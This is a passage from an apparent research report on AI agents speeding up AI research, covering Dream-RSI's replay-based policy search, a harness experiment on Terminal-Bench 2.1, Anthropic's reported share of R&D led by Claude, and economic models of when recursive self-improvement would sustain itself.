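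score = quality × (1 − attempts used / attempts recorded)

where quality is the policy's best result divided by the best in the tree. A policy that finds the best of 100 recorded attempts after 40 scores 0.60, and one that finds it after 20 scores 0.80. The full score also subtracts a penalty for running attempts one at a time.

On eight of their nine tasks, Zheng and colleagues compared Dream-RSI with an otherwise identical system that kept its first policy. Four of these tasks involved writing fast programs for graphics processors. On two of them, Dream-RSI reached about the same speed with 2.43 and 1.79 times fewer attempts. On the other two, its programs were 2.09 and 1.44 times faster after a similar number of attempts. The table shows the results for the remaining four tasks, with two models for the Lasso solver, a program for a common statistical method.

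| Task | Fixed policy | Dream-RSI |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso solver, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,587 ms, 550 attempts | 2,931 ms, 317 attempts |
| Lasso solver, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2,517 ms, 3,200 attempts | 2,351 ms, 1,879 attempts |
| Sum-difference problem (higher is better) | 1.144047 | 1.145427 |
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |
| Autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.456001 | 1.456375 |

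With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Lasso solver was faster on average only because of one large dataset, and it was slower on the other five. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, it was faster on five of the six. The savings in attempts are therefore more convincing than the improvements in the solutions.

The ninth task was to improve an agent's harness. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 72.5% to 80.9%. The experiment had no fixed-policy control because another full search would have cost over $100,000, so the new policies may have contributed nothing to this gain. The search also selected its best harness using the same 89 tasks. Meta-Harness, another method for improving harnesses, reached 79%.

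Replay can only return what an earlier search found. If a policy tries to continue from an attempt that the original search abandoned, replay has no result to return, even if the next step would have been a breakthrough. Quality also can't exceed the best recorded result, so replay favors policies that reach known results sooner. Zheng and colleagues point out that the chosen policy never scores worse than its predecessor, but this guarantee covers only the old trees. The order of attempts also matters, because agents read earlier proposals before making a new one and might have proposed something else if the order had been different.

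Keeping more trees may reduce the bias toward caution. On one graphics task, the system reached a speed score of 1.90 when it tested policies on all past trees and 1.59 when it used only the latest. But it also made more attempts when it used all past trees (786 instead of 430), which could account for the difference.

### The loop through AI research

If agents speed up AI research, the research may produce better agents, which speed it up further. This compounding gain would be much larger than any gain from a store of notes. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise the work, and the percentages are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company has also reported running about 30,000 agents at a time on one platform. Yet it found in September that progress had not sustained a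 twofold acceleration.

These figures are compatible. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, the total time would fall to 74% of the original, and research would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the speed this way would require removing half of the work. The estimate is rough, because agents can also run experiments that people would never have had time for. The number of agents is even harder to interpret, since 30,000 agents can duplicate each other's experiments, as three laboratories did.

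In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the feedback would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself, meaning that it continues with no growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. Their economic model starts with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train an AI model of the same ability. By one measure, this efficiency rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

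Efficiency affects later progress in two ways. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, usually for the worse because the easy ideas go first. It also makes AI systems more capable, and they can then help find improvements. Cunningham and colleagues measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if

d + k × m > 1

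Here d is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to existing efficiency, k is their elasticity with respect to AI capability, and m is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency.

Suppose d is 0.5, k is 0.5 and m is 0.6. The sum is 0.8, so doubling efficiency makes improvements arrive 2^0.8 = 1.74 times as fast. Because this is less than double, the percentage growth rate falls. The sum plays the same role as b in the growth rule from the start of this report, where any b above zero counts as compounding, so AI research could compound and still slow down in percentage terms.

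Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the condition holds if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate from speed-ups reported among AI engineers that the actual increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point would multiply productivity by 4.0, while a 9% gain would multiply it by 2.4. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, but that it has been getting stronger.

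The gap between 9% and 15% is not large for such rough data. Two of the researchers, in a note for METR (2026), an organization that measures AI capabilities, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. But k may fall if research runs short of something better models can't supply, such as computing power for experiments, good data or human judgment about what to study. Models might also get better at AI research without getting much better at other work.

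The lack of a sustained doubling at Anthropic also doesn't settle the question, because speed and self-amplification differ. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-amplification with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Above 1, each improvement has larger effects in the next development cycle, and below 1 the effects die out. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be fast while the number is below 1, for example because companies keep buying more computers.

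*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loop, in which a richer economy pays for more research. In its simulation, fully automated software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to explosive growth within six years. This result is compatible with the 9% estimate because the simulation assumes a degree of automation that no company has reported. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* instead predicts roughly linear progress, because adding agents and computing power also increases loss and repetition. AgentRxiv's overlapping experiments and the alignment researchers' shrinking variety of ideas fit that view, though on a very small scale.

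### Shared records and better backbones

AgentRxiv most cleanly separates the effect of shared reports from that of the underlying model, because o3-mini did the research in every run. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose 3.6 points without access to earlier reports and 8 points with it, a difference of 4.4 points. Changing the model can easily have a larger effect. Across four benchmarks, GPT-4o mini averaged 64.5% without the laboratory's best technique and 68.3% with it, while the larger GPT-4o averaged 71.9% without it. The technique added only 1.6 points to GPT-4o's average.

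Dream-RSI's results on the Lasso solver support the same conclusion. Learning a new policy cut the average running time by 18% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 7% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Switching from 3.1 Pro to 3.7 Flash with a fixed policy cut it by 30%, although the search with 3.7 Flash also made almost six times as many attempts. Anthropic's rise from under 1% to 26% can't be split between its models and the tools around them, because both changed together.

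A better backbone model might also gain more from the same archive, which would raise k in Cunningham and colleagues' condition. Researchers could test this by running the laboratory with an older and a newer model, each with and without the archive. If the archive added 4 points with the older model and 8 with the newer one, that would indicate that better models make shared records more valuable. Most of the memory systems described earlier helped newer models less, but the result could differ for research findings because even a newer model is unlikely to know them already.

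The agents' discoveries in these experiments mostly didn't make the agents themselves better researchers. AgentRxiv's best technique improved GPT-4o mini but couldn't have helped o3-mini, which did the research, because the technique relies on the temperature setting. Dream-RSI used its improved policies in later searches, but the harness it discovered never ran those searches. The closest to agents improving their own research ability is a further experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The test measured how safely the new model behaved, not whether it was a better researcher than Sonnet 5.
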